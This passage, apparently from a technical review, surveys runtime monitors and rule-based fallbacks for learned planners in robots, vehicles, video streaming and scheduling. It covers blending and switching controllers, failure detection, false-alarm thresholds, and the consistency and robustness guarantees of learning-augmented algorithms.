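Instead of switching abruptly, the monitor can mix the two controllers' commands:

command = (1 − λ) × planner's command + λ × fallback's command

The backup controller's weight, λ, rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches the edge of the recoverable set. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposed an early version of this blending. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a blended filter for the VISTA F-16, a research jet, in which the pilot or AI system flies the aircraft far from the edge and the backup controller flies it at the edge.

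*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, including Simplex developer Sha, 2026) uses blending to help a planner learn while it operates. The planner learns little when the fallback takes over completely, because the outcome no longer depends on its command. If the two commands are blended, the planner's command still affects the outcome.

AutoSafe also learns how sharply λ should rise as the safety margin shrinks. With a sharpness of 5, for example, the fallback's share is about 8% when half of the margin remains and 60% when a tenth remains. When no margin remains, the fallback always takes over completely.

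Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with ordinary Simplex switching on four simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. AutoSafe had no safety violations. Simplex had none on two tasks, very few on a walking robot and an average of 50 on a quadcopter, where it also learned almost nothing. The two were closer on the simplest tasks, and Simplex scored slightly better at controlling blood glucose. AutoSafe also learned safely on a real cart with a balanced pole. These results support blending for planners that are still learning, but they don't show that blending helps planners that have finished training.

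Blending can also be dangerous, because a mixture of two safe commands isn't always safe. If the planner steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two controllers can cancel each other out, and that it is hard to prove a mixture safe in every state. With a complete switch, engineers only have to prove that the fallback is safe on its own.

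## How does a system detect that its planner is failing?

A monitor can hand control to the fallback when a plan breaks a constraint it can check, when the plan arrives late, when the planner's inputs look unfamiliar, or when the model's estimates disagree with each other. Constraint checks and timers are the easiest to include in a safety proof. The other two triggers can warn of problems that no rule covers, but they miss many failures.

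### What each trigger catches and misses

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The plan breaks a checkable constraint | Plans that would cross a known limit | Dangers that the constraint leaves out or the forecast gets wrong |
| The plan arrives late | Crashed or overloaded software | Bad plans that arrive on time |
| The inputs look unfamiliar | Conditions unlike the training data | Mistakes in familiar conditions |
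| The model's estimates disagree | Situations where training left the answer unclear | Confident mistakes |

*SafeSABR* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler constraint than staying inside the recoverable set. It deals with video streaming over Starlink satellites, where the connection speed can drop suddenly. A learned planner requests each four-second piece of video at one of six quality levels. A monitor cautiously forecasts the connection speed and checks that the piece would arrive before the viewer runs out of stored video. If it wouldn't, the monitor lowers the request to the highest quality that passes.

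Suppose the viewer has 10 seconds of usable stored video and the forecast download speed is 40 megabits per second. A 4-second piece of video encoded at 120 megabits per second would take 12 seconds to download, so the monitor rejects it. The monitor would accept a piece of the same length at 60 megabits per second, because it would download in 6 seconds.

Adding this check to the same planner reduced the share of sessions with more than 10 seconds of stalling from 17.3% to 7.2%. The monitor changed only 4.3% of requests, and the overall quality score fell by about 1%. But the check depends on the forecast, and in the slowest 30% of moments, even the cautious forecast was too high 69% of the time. An overestimate does little harm when the viewer has plenty of stored video, which probably explains why the check still worked well.

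The simplest trigger is a timer that fires when the planner misses a deadline, because it doesn't need to examine the plan. The deadline only has to leave the fallback enough time to act. A similar check can detect a robot that produces commands on time but makes no progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses separate detectors for robots that behave erratically and robots that behave consistently but stall, because a check for erratic commands would miss one that has stalled.

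Unfamiliar inputs are harder to recognise. In *REDOUBT*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested detectors on four learned driving planners, treating rare types of scene as unfamiliar. Their own detector was the best on average, but when set to accept 95% of familiar scenes, it also accepted 55% to 61% of unfamiliar ones.

Two examples show why one trigger isn't enough. One planner had trained on left turns in dense traffic but still planned a path into another vehicle, which a check for unfamiliar inputs would miss. Another planner was confident about a kind of turn across traffic that was missing from its training data, so a check on its confidence would miss the problem.

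### An early comparison on video streaming

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three ways of detecting that a learned planner is in a situation it can't handle. The comparison used video streaming, where a bad decision annoys viewers without injuring anyone.

The planner, Pensieve, had learned to choose the quality of each piece of video based on recent network conditions. The fallback was a rule that chose the quality based on how much video the player had stored. Rotman and colleagues trained a version of Pensieve on each of six sets of network speeds, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial, and tested each version on all six. The score rewarded high quality and penalised stalls and changes in quality.

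Pensieve beat the rule every time when its training and test data came from the same set. In the 30 combinations where they came from different sets, it usually lost to the rule and sometimes did worse than choosing the video quality at random.

The team then added a monitor that could hand over to the rule, and tried three signals:

- **Unfamiliar inputs:** A program learned the range of network speeds in the training data. The monitor handed over when three samples in a row fell outside that range.
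- **Disagreement over actions:** The team trained five copies of Pensieve on the same data, starting from different random weights. The monitor handed over when their choices of quality differed too much.
- **Disagreement over value:** The team trained five networks to predict the future score of a single copy of Pensieve. The monitor handed over when their predictions differed too much.

A monitor that constantly hands over to the rule can look good on unfamiliar networks simply because it rarely uses the planner. To make the comparison fair, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three versions earned the same score on familiar networks. That score was higher than the rule's but lower than Pensieve's without a monitor, so false alarms reduced performance somewhat.

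The table compares the three signals over the 30 mismatched combinations.

| Signal | Worst score | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Highest of the three | Highest of the three | Below value disagreement |
| Disagreement over value | In between | In between | Highest of the three |
| Disagreement over actions | Far below the others | Below random choice | About the same as unfamiliar inputs |

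All three signals improved on unprotected Pensieve's worst, average and median scores. Disagreement over actions had a slightly better median than the other two, but it failed badly in some combinations.

Rotman and colleagues suggest that this happened because there can be several good ways to do the same task, so the five copies of Pensieve could disagree on a familiar network without any of them being wrong. To avoid constant false alarms, the team had to set a high threshold for disagreement, which meant the system could miss real trouble on an unfamiliar network. The value networks didn't have this problem because they were all evaluating the same copy of Pensieve.

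The choice between the other two signals depends on how much risk is acceptable. A check for unfamiliar inputs switches to the fallback even when the planner could have handled them. Value disagreement lets the planner continue as long as the predictions agree, which increases both the potential gain and the potential loss if the predictions are wrong. The input check took less than eight seconds to train, while each value network took about four hours and each copy of Pensieve about eight.

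The study used one planner, one fallback and one video, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Its explanation for the poor result fits later work in robotics.

### What newer detectors can do

The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a planner's proposed actions fall into a few clear groups or are scattered across many possibilities, and counts only scattered proposals as uncertainty. This works better than measuring how far apart the proposals are, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may propose widely separated paths even though it is handling the situation well.

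The monitor combines this signal with a check for unfamiliar inputs and sums both over a short period so that a single odd reading doesn't trigger an alarm. The table shows average results over five robot tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Sensitive | 91% | 65% |
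| Both signals are high | Strict | 59% | 87% |
| Either signal is high | Sensitive | 100% | 5% |
| Either signal is high | Strict | 93% | 43% |

Römer and colleagues prefer to require both signals, because robots can often handle something new. They suggest acting on either signal alone when a failure could injure someone, though this would interrupt almost every successful run at the sensitive threshold.

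Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using only successful runs, since causing failures on purpose can damage a robot. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) takes the same approach. With the strict threshold, Römer and colleagues can guarantee a maximum false-alarm rate in familiar conditions, but they can't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, which matters more for a safety case.

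The monitor developed by Wang and colleagues raises an alarm if either the input or the decision looks doubtful. It caught 90.5% of potentially unsafe driving scenes, while two simpler methods caught 55% and 66%. The researchers counted every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even if the car drove through it without a violation, so the 90.5% is not the share of accidents the monitor would have predicted.

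Detection also works on real machines. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on simulated movements of a humanoid robot. In 78 trials on the real robot, the monitor's detection rate for abnormal behaviour was 89%.

### Where to set the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the monitor switches to the fallback unnecessarily and the system loses the benefit of the planner, while a threshold that is too high leaves a failing planner in control. False alarms can also reduce safety because operators may learn to ignore alerts, according to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

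*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many false alarms would be acceptable for simulated robot arms. After an alarm, the robot stops, resets and starts again. The calculation assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt.

In one of the main tests, about 137 of every 1,000 attempts failed by running out of time. A perfect monitor would stop these attempts at the start and save about 0.23 each, or 31 in total. Each false alarm loses about 1.3, because the robot has to reset and repeat the task. The savings would therefore offset only 24 false alarms among the 863 attempts that would have succeeded, a rate of 2.8%.

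Real monitors did worse. One raised an alarm when the arm had not moved far for some time. It caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, when there was less time left to save. This lowered the highest tolerable false-alarm rate to 1.0%, but the actual rate was 7.25%, above the team's 5% target. In the two main tests, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

Those figures suit a robot whose failures only waste time. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to 100 resets, and a perfect monitor could prevent it, the same formula would allow a false-alarm rate of about 93%. A threshold suitable for sorting parcels could therefore be far too high for a machine working near people.

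An alarm can also be correct but too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed attempts from many earlier saved moments. Only 14 of 66 failures had a saved moment from which the planner had at least an even chance of succeeding. This number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a simple scripted recovery, such as letting go and pulling back. The last such moment typically came at step 64, long before the average alarm.

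There is even less time to react when a robot is falling. The monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) switches to a balancing controller when a walking robot seems unable to recover or when the monitor's estimate is very uncertain. It raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking. Under the hardest pushes, its highest-confidence warnings came on average 0.58 seconds before the robot's body hit the ground.

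Frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 checks is 63%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits this chance over a whole run by treating the evidence like a series of bets.

One monitor tracks a learned danger score that should not rise on average if the system's safety certificate is valid. It also keeps an evidence value, which starts at 1. At each step, the monitor multiplies this value by a number above 1 if the danger score has risen and by a number below 1 if the score has fallen. While the certificate is valid, the evidence value does not grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Raising an alarm at 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run, however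 often the monitor checks. However, evidence of a real problem takes time to build up. If the problem increased the value by 10% at each step, the alarm would come after 32 steps.

### Planners that keep trying

The chance of admitting an unsafe plan also grows when a planner can propose another plan after each rejection. As in the first section's example from Wan and colleagues, a test that wrongly admits 5% of unsafe plans has a 40% chance of admitting at least one in ten independent tries and a 92% chance in 50. This can happen even if the planner isn't malicious, because many planners routinely generate several plans and use the first that passes.

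The result depends on how the errors are related. If one bad sensor reading causes the same mistake for every plan, retrying leaves the figure at 5%. At worst, the test makes its mistakes on different plans at different times, so at least one unsafe plan passes in 50% of cases after ten tries and in every case after 20.

Wan and colleagues recommend certifying a whole set of actions in advance. The monitor uses sensor readings to determine which states the system could be in, then allows only actions that would be safe in all of those states.

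For example, a car's sensors might show with 95% confidence that the gap ahead is between 28 and 32 metres. The monitor then admits only accelerations that would be safe with a 28-metre gap. An admitted action can be unsafe only if the true gap is shorter than that, so the chance that the set of admitted actions contains an unsafe one is at most 5%, however many actions the planner proposes. Wan and colleagues proved that a limit on the risk of admitting an unsafe action can hold for every possible planner only if the monitor certifies the whole set in this way.

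A 95% guarantee has to apply to all the measurements together. If the monitor uses 13 independent measurements and each has a 95% chance of being within its range, the chance that all of them are is only 51%. The guarantee must also hold over time, so the ranges must be wide enough for the whole trip. The planner must also be unable to bypass the check. Skipping it whenever the planner reports high confidence would remove the guarantee.

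### Situations that look the same

No monitor can detect a danger that does not affect its data. Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van at full speed. The road behind the van may be empty, or a child may be about to step out, and the sensors give the same readings in both cases. The monitor will therefore allow full speed equally often in both. If it refuses in 95% of the dangerous cases, it will also needlessly refuse in 95% of the harmless ones.

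Wan and colleagues proved a general form of this limit:

wrong admissions + needless refusals + difference in readings ≥ 1

The first two terms are probabilities. The third is 0 if the two situations always produce the same readings and 1 if the readings never overlap. If the third term is 0.3, the two error rates must add up to at least 70%. More analysis of the same readings can't lower this limit, but a sensor that covers the area behind the van could.

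A system can still be safe when it cannot distinguish a dangerous situation from a harmless one. Engineers may be able to rule out the dangerous situation beforehand, for instance by fencing off the road. The planner can also choose an action that is safe in both situations, such as slowing down. If there is no such action, the monitor can hand over to a fallback certified for both.

### Safe commands that make the mission impossible

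A planner can also fail when every command it gives is safe. A delivery drone might avoid every obstacle but fly too far to get back to a landing site on its remaining battery. Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a monitor that checks whether the mission would still be achievable after each command in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*.

In Tsai and Hariri's driving simulator, the car had to visit checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. The monitor predicted the effects of each command several steps ahead. If any predicted state was unsafe or made the mission impossible, a fallback slowed the car and kept it in its lane. The researchers deliberately introduced faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint, and ran each monitor 108 times.

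| Monitor | Missions completed | Rate of detecting mission faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% |
| Driving safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 73% | 59% |

The Simplex monitor detected none of these faults because it didn't have the mission's rules. The monitor in the third row had the rules and detected many of the faults, but often too late to save the mission. The completion rate was 52% with one step of lookahead and 72% with four. Eight steps brought almost no further gain.

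The method also worked with a learned planner. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, the planner completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with a driving-safety monitor and 75% with the mission-level monitor. In runs without faults, the mission-level monitor rejected 1% to 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked.

In the main test, 30 missions still failed with the mission-level monitor in use. The fallback had taken over at some point in all 30 but couldn't rescue them, and 24 also involved a driving-safety failure. Detection was late or missing in only nine. Preventing most of these failures would therefore have required a more capable fallback that could plan a new route as well as slow down and stay in its lane.

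## Can the cost of trusting a wrong scheduler be bounded?

The loss from trusting a wrong scheduler can be bounded for some problems, but the bound usually has to be part of the scheduling method from the start. Adding a switch to a simple rule afterwards doesn't automatically provide one.

In scheduling and allocation, a bad decision often causes delay or waste rather than a crash, so the question is how much worse the result is than the best possible one. Graham proved a limit on this gap for list scheduling, a rule that uses no forecast. Algorithms with predictions use a forecast, often from a learned model, and have a proven limit on the loss if the forecast is wrong.

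Two competitive ratios describe such a method:

- **Consistency** is the worst-case ratio of the method's cost to the best possible cost when the forecast is right.
- **Robustness** is the worst-case ratio however wrong the forecast is.

Lower is better for both, and 1 is perfect. Following a forecast blindly gives a consistency of 1, but the loss when the forecast is wrong is often unbounded.

### When to stop renting and buy

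The standard example is the ski-rental problem. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs 10, but the skier doesn't know how long the season will last. With hindsight, the best choice is to buy on the first day if the season lasts at least 10 days, and to rent otherwise. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) compares this to a company deciding whether to pay for cloud servers as it uses them or reserve them for a year.

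Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. If the season ends that day, the skier has paid 19 instead of 10. The ratio approaches 2 as skis get more expensive.

Relying completely on a forecast can be much worse. If the forecast is 5 days and the season lasts 100, a skier who keeps renting pays 100 instead of 10, and the ratio grows with the length of the season.

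*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 paper) proposes a compromise with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is at least 10 days, the skier buys at the start of day 10λ; otherwise, at the start of day 10/λ, if the season lasts that long. Both day numbers are rounded up. The consistency is at most 1 + λ and the robustness at most 1 + 1/λ.

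With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 5 or day 20, and the limits are 1.5 and 3.

| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 12 days | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 12 days | 5 days | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 5 days | 5 days | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 days | 20 days | 19 + 10 = 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

The ratio is worst when the season ends on the day the skier buys. A longer season can't make it worse, because the skier has nothing more to pay.

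A smaller λ gives the forecast more weight. With λ = 0.2, the skier buys on day 2 or day 50, and the limits are 1.2 and 6. Wei and Zhang show that no fixed rule can beat this trade-off when skis cost much more than a day's rent. The skier has to buy early to do well when a long forecast is right, but the season might end that same day. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) improves on the rule for particular forecasts, though the overall worst case can't improve.

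Choosing the purchase day at random gives a better trade-off on average. For expensive skis and a robustness of 3, this lowers the consistency from 1.5 to about 1.22. But an unlucky skier could buy on the first day of a one-day season, so a limit on the average is less useful for a decision made only once.

Because forecasts are rarely exactly right, the guarantee's smoothness, meaning how quickly it weakens as the error grows, also matters. With λ = 0.5 and a best possible cost of 10, each day of error adds at most 0.2 to the guaranteed ratio, up to the limit of 3. In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, skis cost 100 and seasons lasted up to 400 days. The rule with λ = 0.5 outperformed the best method without a forecast even when the forecast error had a standard deviation of 200 days.

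### Scheduling jobs by predicted length

The same idea works for scheduling jobs of unknown length on one machine to minimise the sum of their completion times. Running the shortest job first is optimal when the lengths are known, so an obvious method is to use predicted lengths instead. The cautious alternative is round robin, which gives all unfinished jobs equal turns, so short jobs finish fairly early even though nobody knows in advance which ones they are. Round robin's total is never more than twice the best possible, and no fixed rule without a forecast has a better limit that holds however many jobs there are.

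Kumar and colleagues divide the machine's time between the two methods. A share λ goes to the unfinished job with the shortest predicted length, and the rest goes to equal turns for all unfinished jobs. They proved these limits:

consistency ≤ (1 + λ)/(2λ)

robustness ≤ 2/(1 − λ)

The robustness limit follows from round robin's own limit, a total completion time at most twice the best possible. With λ = 0.5, round robin gets half of the machine's time, so it takes twice as long and its total is at most four times the best possible. The other half of the machine's time can only make jobs finish sooner.

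Suppose there are nine one-minute jobs and one 100-minute job. In the best order, their completion times add up to 154 minutes. The table compares a correct forecast with one that wrongly puts the long job first.

| Method | Total, correct forecast | Total, wrong forecast | Consistency limit | Robustness limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted first | 154 | 1,045 | 1 | None for all numbers of jobs |
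| Round robin | 199 | 199 | 2 | 2 |
| Divided time, λ = 0.5 | 169 | 289 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Divided time, λ = 0.8 | 159 | 559 | 1.125 | 10 |

With λ = 0.5, a correct forecast gives two-thirds of the possible saving over round robin. A wrong forecast adds 90 minutes to round robin's total, whereas a scheduler that relies completely on the forecast adds 846.

A small value of the parameter λ gives the forecast more weight in ski rental but less in job scheduling. An engineer who sets λ to 0.1 to be cautious would get a robustness limit of about 2.2 in job scheduling but 11 in ski rental.

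These limits also apply to the total, not to each job. With λ = 0.5 and the wrong forecast, the short jobs all finish at minute 20, compared with minute 10 under round robin. If one of them were an urgent blood test due within 15 minutes, it would be late even though the total was well within its limit. A system with hard deadlines therefore needs a separate guarantee for them.

### The best possible trade-off

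Dividing the machine's time into fixed shares is simple but wasteful. In *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, Benomar and Perchet (2026) found the best trade-off that any deterministic method can guarantee for every number of jobs.

| Robustness limit | Consistency with fixed shares | Best possible consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.125 | 1.01 |

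With a robustness limit of 3, fixed shares guarantee no more than round robin, which uses no forecast. The best method comes within 16% of the ideal total when the forecast is right.

For example, suppose ten jobs are waiting and the scheduler runs only the first one for a minute. The jobs have then waited a total of 10 minutes. If the other nine need only a moment each, running them first would have reduced the total to about 1 minute. The total wait is already 10 times that of the best plan, so a scheduler limited to 3 times the best has to give the other jobs some time from the beginning.

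Benomar and Perchet's method repeats this calculation as it runs, comparing the cost so far with the best possible cost if every unfinished job ended immediately. While the ratio is below the limit, the predicted-shortest job can run alone. At the limit, the other jobs get just enough time to keep the ratio from rising. This is similar to keeping a vehicle inside its recoverable set, because the scheduler never enters a state from which it can't meet its limit.

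Any method without random choices has to meet the same condition, because the unfinished jobs could all be about to end. Therefore, no such method can guarantee a better trade-off.

### Why a live switch doesn't inherit the limit

Many systems instead let a learned scheduler run alone and hand over to a simple rule when a monitor detects a problem, such as an unfamiliar input. The simple rule's limit assumes that the rule was in charge from the start, so it may not hold for the whole system when the rule takes over partway through.

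**The error may show too late.** Suppose the forecast is correct for the 100-minute job but is 200 minutes for each one-minute job. The scheduler runs the long job first, and it finishes on time. The error first shows at minute 101, when a job forecast to take 200 minutes finishes after one. If round robin takes over then, the other eight jobs all finish at minute 109 and the total is 1,073 minutes. That is about seven times the best possible total, whereas round robin used from the start never exceeds twice the best. Not switching would give a slightly lower total of 1,045 minutes.

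**Earlier decisions may be irreversible.** A scheduler can pause a computer program, but a factory can't always stop a kiln firing halfway through. Kumar and colleagues note that no method can give a useful limit for their scheduling problem if jobs can't be interrupted. In ski rental, the skier can't return the skis, so the rule has to limit the possible loss before the skier buys them.

**The simple rule may be impossible to follow from the current state.** If a planner has already given out 90 of a clinic's 100 vaccine doses, the clinic can no longer follow a rule that reserves 30 for high-risk patients. Even when a switch is possible, it can hurt performance. A computer cache keeps a small amount of data ready for quick access, and two methods of choosing that data may keep different items. Switching methods can cause delays while the cache fetches what the new method needs.

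One way to avoid these problems is to choose a method before starting and keep to it. *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching* (2025) discusses this approach for problems such as ride-sharing, where assignments are irrevocable. A coin toss decides whether to follow the forecast throughout or use a safe method that achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. With a fair coin, the average is at least 82% of the best possible value if the forecast is right and 32% if it is wrong. This works because a bad match can't have negative value. When the goal is to minimise a cost with no upper limit, a coin toss doesn't limit the average cost of following a wrong forecast.

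### A live switch with a proof

A live switch can have a proved limit if the method controls the cost before the switch. Li, Christianson and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Consistency-Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling*, designed one for jobs that can be paused at no cost:

1. The scheduler runs round robin for a calculated time.
2. It then runs the jobs one at a time in order of predicted length.
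3. At the first forecast error, it returns to round robin until all the jobs are finished.

Li and colleagues proved that the final ratio of actual cost to best possible cost can't exceed the larger of round robin's own limit and the ratio at the moment of the switch, which counts only the work done so far. In the example with the late switch, the ratio at minute 101 is already 9.9 (1,009 minutes against 102). The first stage prevents such a high ratio by giving every job some time before the scheduler relies on the forecast.

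The weakness of this design is that even a tiny error triggers the switch. Benomar and Perchet compared methods with a robustness limit of 3 in simulations of 100 jobs. With perfect forecasts, their own method was 3% to 9% above the best possible total, and Li and colleagues' was 19% above it. When the forecasts had any random error, Li and colleagues' method behaved just like round robin. This was an advantage when a few jobs were very long and the forecasts were very poor, because Benomar and Perchet's method kept using the poor forecasts.

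Li and colleagues also propose a version that tolerates small errors. Tolerating errors of up to 10% raises the robustness limit by 21%, for example from 3 to 3.63. Setting this tolerance is like setting a monitor's alarm threshold, except that the proof shows in advance how much a more tolerant setting raises the limit.

### Proved methods and operational safeguards

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a September 2026 survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues, distinguishes methods with a proved limit on cost from operational safeguards. The first kind has a rule designed for a particular problem and a theorem about its cost. An operational safeguard, such as a spending cap or a switch to a simple rule, may work well in practice, but monitoring the cost or running a simple rule alongside the planner doesn't create a guarantee.

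Autopilot, a system that sets how much computing power programs can use, is an example of the second kind. It keeps its settings within limits and changes them gradually, and engineers have evaluated it in production. But no theorem limits how much worse than optimal its decisions can be. The same is true of Decima, a learned scheduler for computing clusters.

Engineers can sometimes modify a learned method so that they can prove a limit on how badly it performs. LRB, which learns what to remove from a cache, was supported only by test results. A newer version adds rules that protect some of the data from removal. With perfect forecasts, it has the fewest possible misses (requests for data that isn't in the cache). However wrong the forecasts are, a cache with room for 100 items has on average at most about 12 times that minimum. The proof depends on details of caching, so engineers can't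 reuse it for a hospital or a power grid.

Even a proved limit may leave out some costs. If the skier pays 2 for the correct 12-day forecast, the total rises from 14 to 16, and the ratio becomes 1.6, above the proved limit of 1.5. A limit for one scheduler also doesn't automatically cover a chain of them. If the first delivers parts late, the second starts with a harder problem, and its limit compares its cost only with that of the best plan for that harder problem.

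*The Safe and Effective Use of Low-Assurance Predictions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) applied methods with proved guarantees to saving energy in real-time scheduling and to combining fast learned classifiers with slower, more reliable ones. Performance improved greatly when the predictions were right and fell only slightly when they were completely wrong.

For a safeguard without a proof, Zhao and colleagues recommend stating which signal triggers it, which actions can still be undone at that point, whether the fallback is feasible from there, and what evidence justifies the switch. They also recommend reporting how often the safeguard intervenes and the resulting cost, because a low intervention rate could mean either that the planner is reliable or that the monitor is missing the planner's mistakes.

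## Do rule-based fallbacks make learned systems safer in practice?

In simulation, rule-based fallbacks have prevented most of the collisions that learned planners would otherwise have caused. The evidence from real use is much weaker. It consists mainly of one short road test, some laboratory demonstrations and companies' accounts of their own products.

### How SafetyNet checks a learned plan

SafetyNet was an early attempt to let a learned planner drive a real car through a busy city with a rule-based fallback. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, trained a neural network to imitate human drivers, using 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The network plans the car's path a few seconds ahead, and a layer of fixed rules checks each plan before the car follows it:

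- **Dynamics:** The layer rejects a path that the car couldn't physically follow, for example because it turns too sharply. The team took the limits from vehicle tests and usually tightened some of them for comfort.
- **Legality:** The layer rejects a path that runs a red light or a stop sign, fails to give way, or leaves the drivable surface.
- **Collisions:** A separate program predicts where other road users will go. The layer rejects a path that overlaps with any of these predictions, or that leaves too little time or distance to another vehicle.

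If the plan passes, the car follows it unchanged. If it fails, the layer generates several simple paths along the lane that hold a steady speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, or make an emergency stop. The layer runs the same three checks on these paths and selects the one closest to the network's plan.

Suppose the network plans to travel 30 metres in the next three seconds, but another car is pulling out and the plan fails the collision check. Holding the current speed would take the car 27 metres and also fail. Following the other car would take it 20 metres, and an emergency stop about 7 metres. Both of these pass, so the fallback layer chooses to follow the other car, which is closer to the original plan and avoids braking harder than necessary.

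### Fewer collisions but slower driving

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving not used in training. The other road users followed their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid a collision. The table shows events per 1,000 simulated miles.

| Event | Planner alone | With the fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
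| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Harsh braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The collision count includes every time the car came within 5 centimetres of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road, so it isn't a crash rate. A close call is an event without a collision in which the car came within 25 centimetres of another road user, was less than 1.5 seconds from hitting something, or was less than a second behind another vehicle.

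The 40% fall in close calls probably understates the improvement, because a collision that the fallback prevents can become a close call. Collisions and close calls together fell about 70%, from 166.0 to 49.6.

The fallback also made the car drive more passively, meaning that it was much slower than the human driver in the recording and had fallen behind. The fallback prevented about 87 collisions per 1,000 miles and added about 63 passive events. Vitelli and colleagues consider this trade-off necessary. However, driving slowly may be more dangerous on real roads than in the simulation, where the cars behind could always brake.

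Most of the network's mistakes had recognisable causes. It cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles as about the same size as others, which in one scene would have led it into a bus. It also sometimes failed to give way at traffic lights. The team traced this last fault to artificial disturbances they had added to the training data to make the network more robust.

More training data reduced the network's own collisions only slowly. With the fallback, collisions stayed close to zero even when the network had trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that engineers could safely deploy such immature planners, which would speed up development. That seems too optimistic, because the fallback would probably intervene much more often with a poor planner, and any gap in its rules would then matter more.

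### SafetyNet on the road

The team then tested SafetyNet on more than 150 miles of driving in downtown San Francisco, with human safety drivers ready to take over. The car merged, gave way to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, so it was a regular part of the driving and not just a rarely used emergency system.

The road test can't show how much safer the fallback made the car, because Vitelli and colleagues didn't run the planner on public roads without the fallback. They also don't report how often the safety drivers intervened or how many of the fallback's takeovers were necessary.

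The distance was also too short to confirm the results from simulation. If the car's true rate were 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, it would have about a 50% chance of driving 150 miles without one. Engineers would need about 650 miles without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below 4.6 per 1,000 miles.

The rule-based fallback didn't prevent some failures. It didn't limit how close the car could get to the lane boundary, and it didn't fully allow for errors in predicting what other road users would do. In one simulated scene, the network planned a path close to the line dividing the two directions of traffic, and the rules accepted it. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance from it.

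This failure shows the difference between checking a plan and checking whether the fallback could still recover. The plan was acceptable if the oncoming vehicle behaved as predicted. A monitor based on the recoverable set would also have checked whether the fallback could recover if the prediction was wrong, and would probably have kept the car further from the line.

### Mosaic: trying another planner before braking

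SafetyNet uses its simple paths only after rejecting the learned plan. Mosaic, which combines PDM-Closed with the partly learned FlowDrive*, instead compares a plan from each at every step. After rejecting any plan likely to cause a collision, it scores the others partly on performance:

performance = (7 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 14

Each mark is between 0 and 1, and a plan gets the full mark for time to collision if the predicted time is at least three seconds. For example, a plan with marks of 0.8 for time to collision, 0.8 for progress and 1 for comfort scores 0.83. A slower plan with marks of 1, 0.6 and 1 scores 0.86, so Mosaic chooses the slower one. Mosaic also multiplies the result by marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction, so a zero for any of these makes the whole score zero.

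In tests by Le Large and colleagues, Mosaic chose the rule-based plan in 28.8% of steps and the FlowDrive* plan in 18.7%. The two plans tied in the remaining steps, and Mosaic is designed to use FlowDrive* in a tie. Mosaic therefore often uses the rule-based plan because it is better, and uses emergency braking only as a last resort.

Mosaic's lead on the nuPlan benchmark also held when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. It scored 95.5, compared with 94.8 for FlowDrive* and 92.8 for PDM-Closed.

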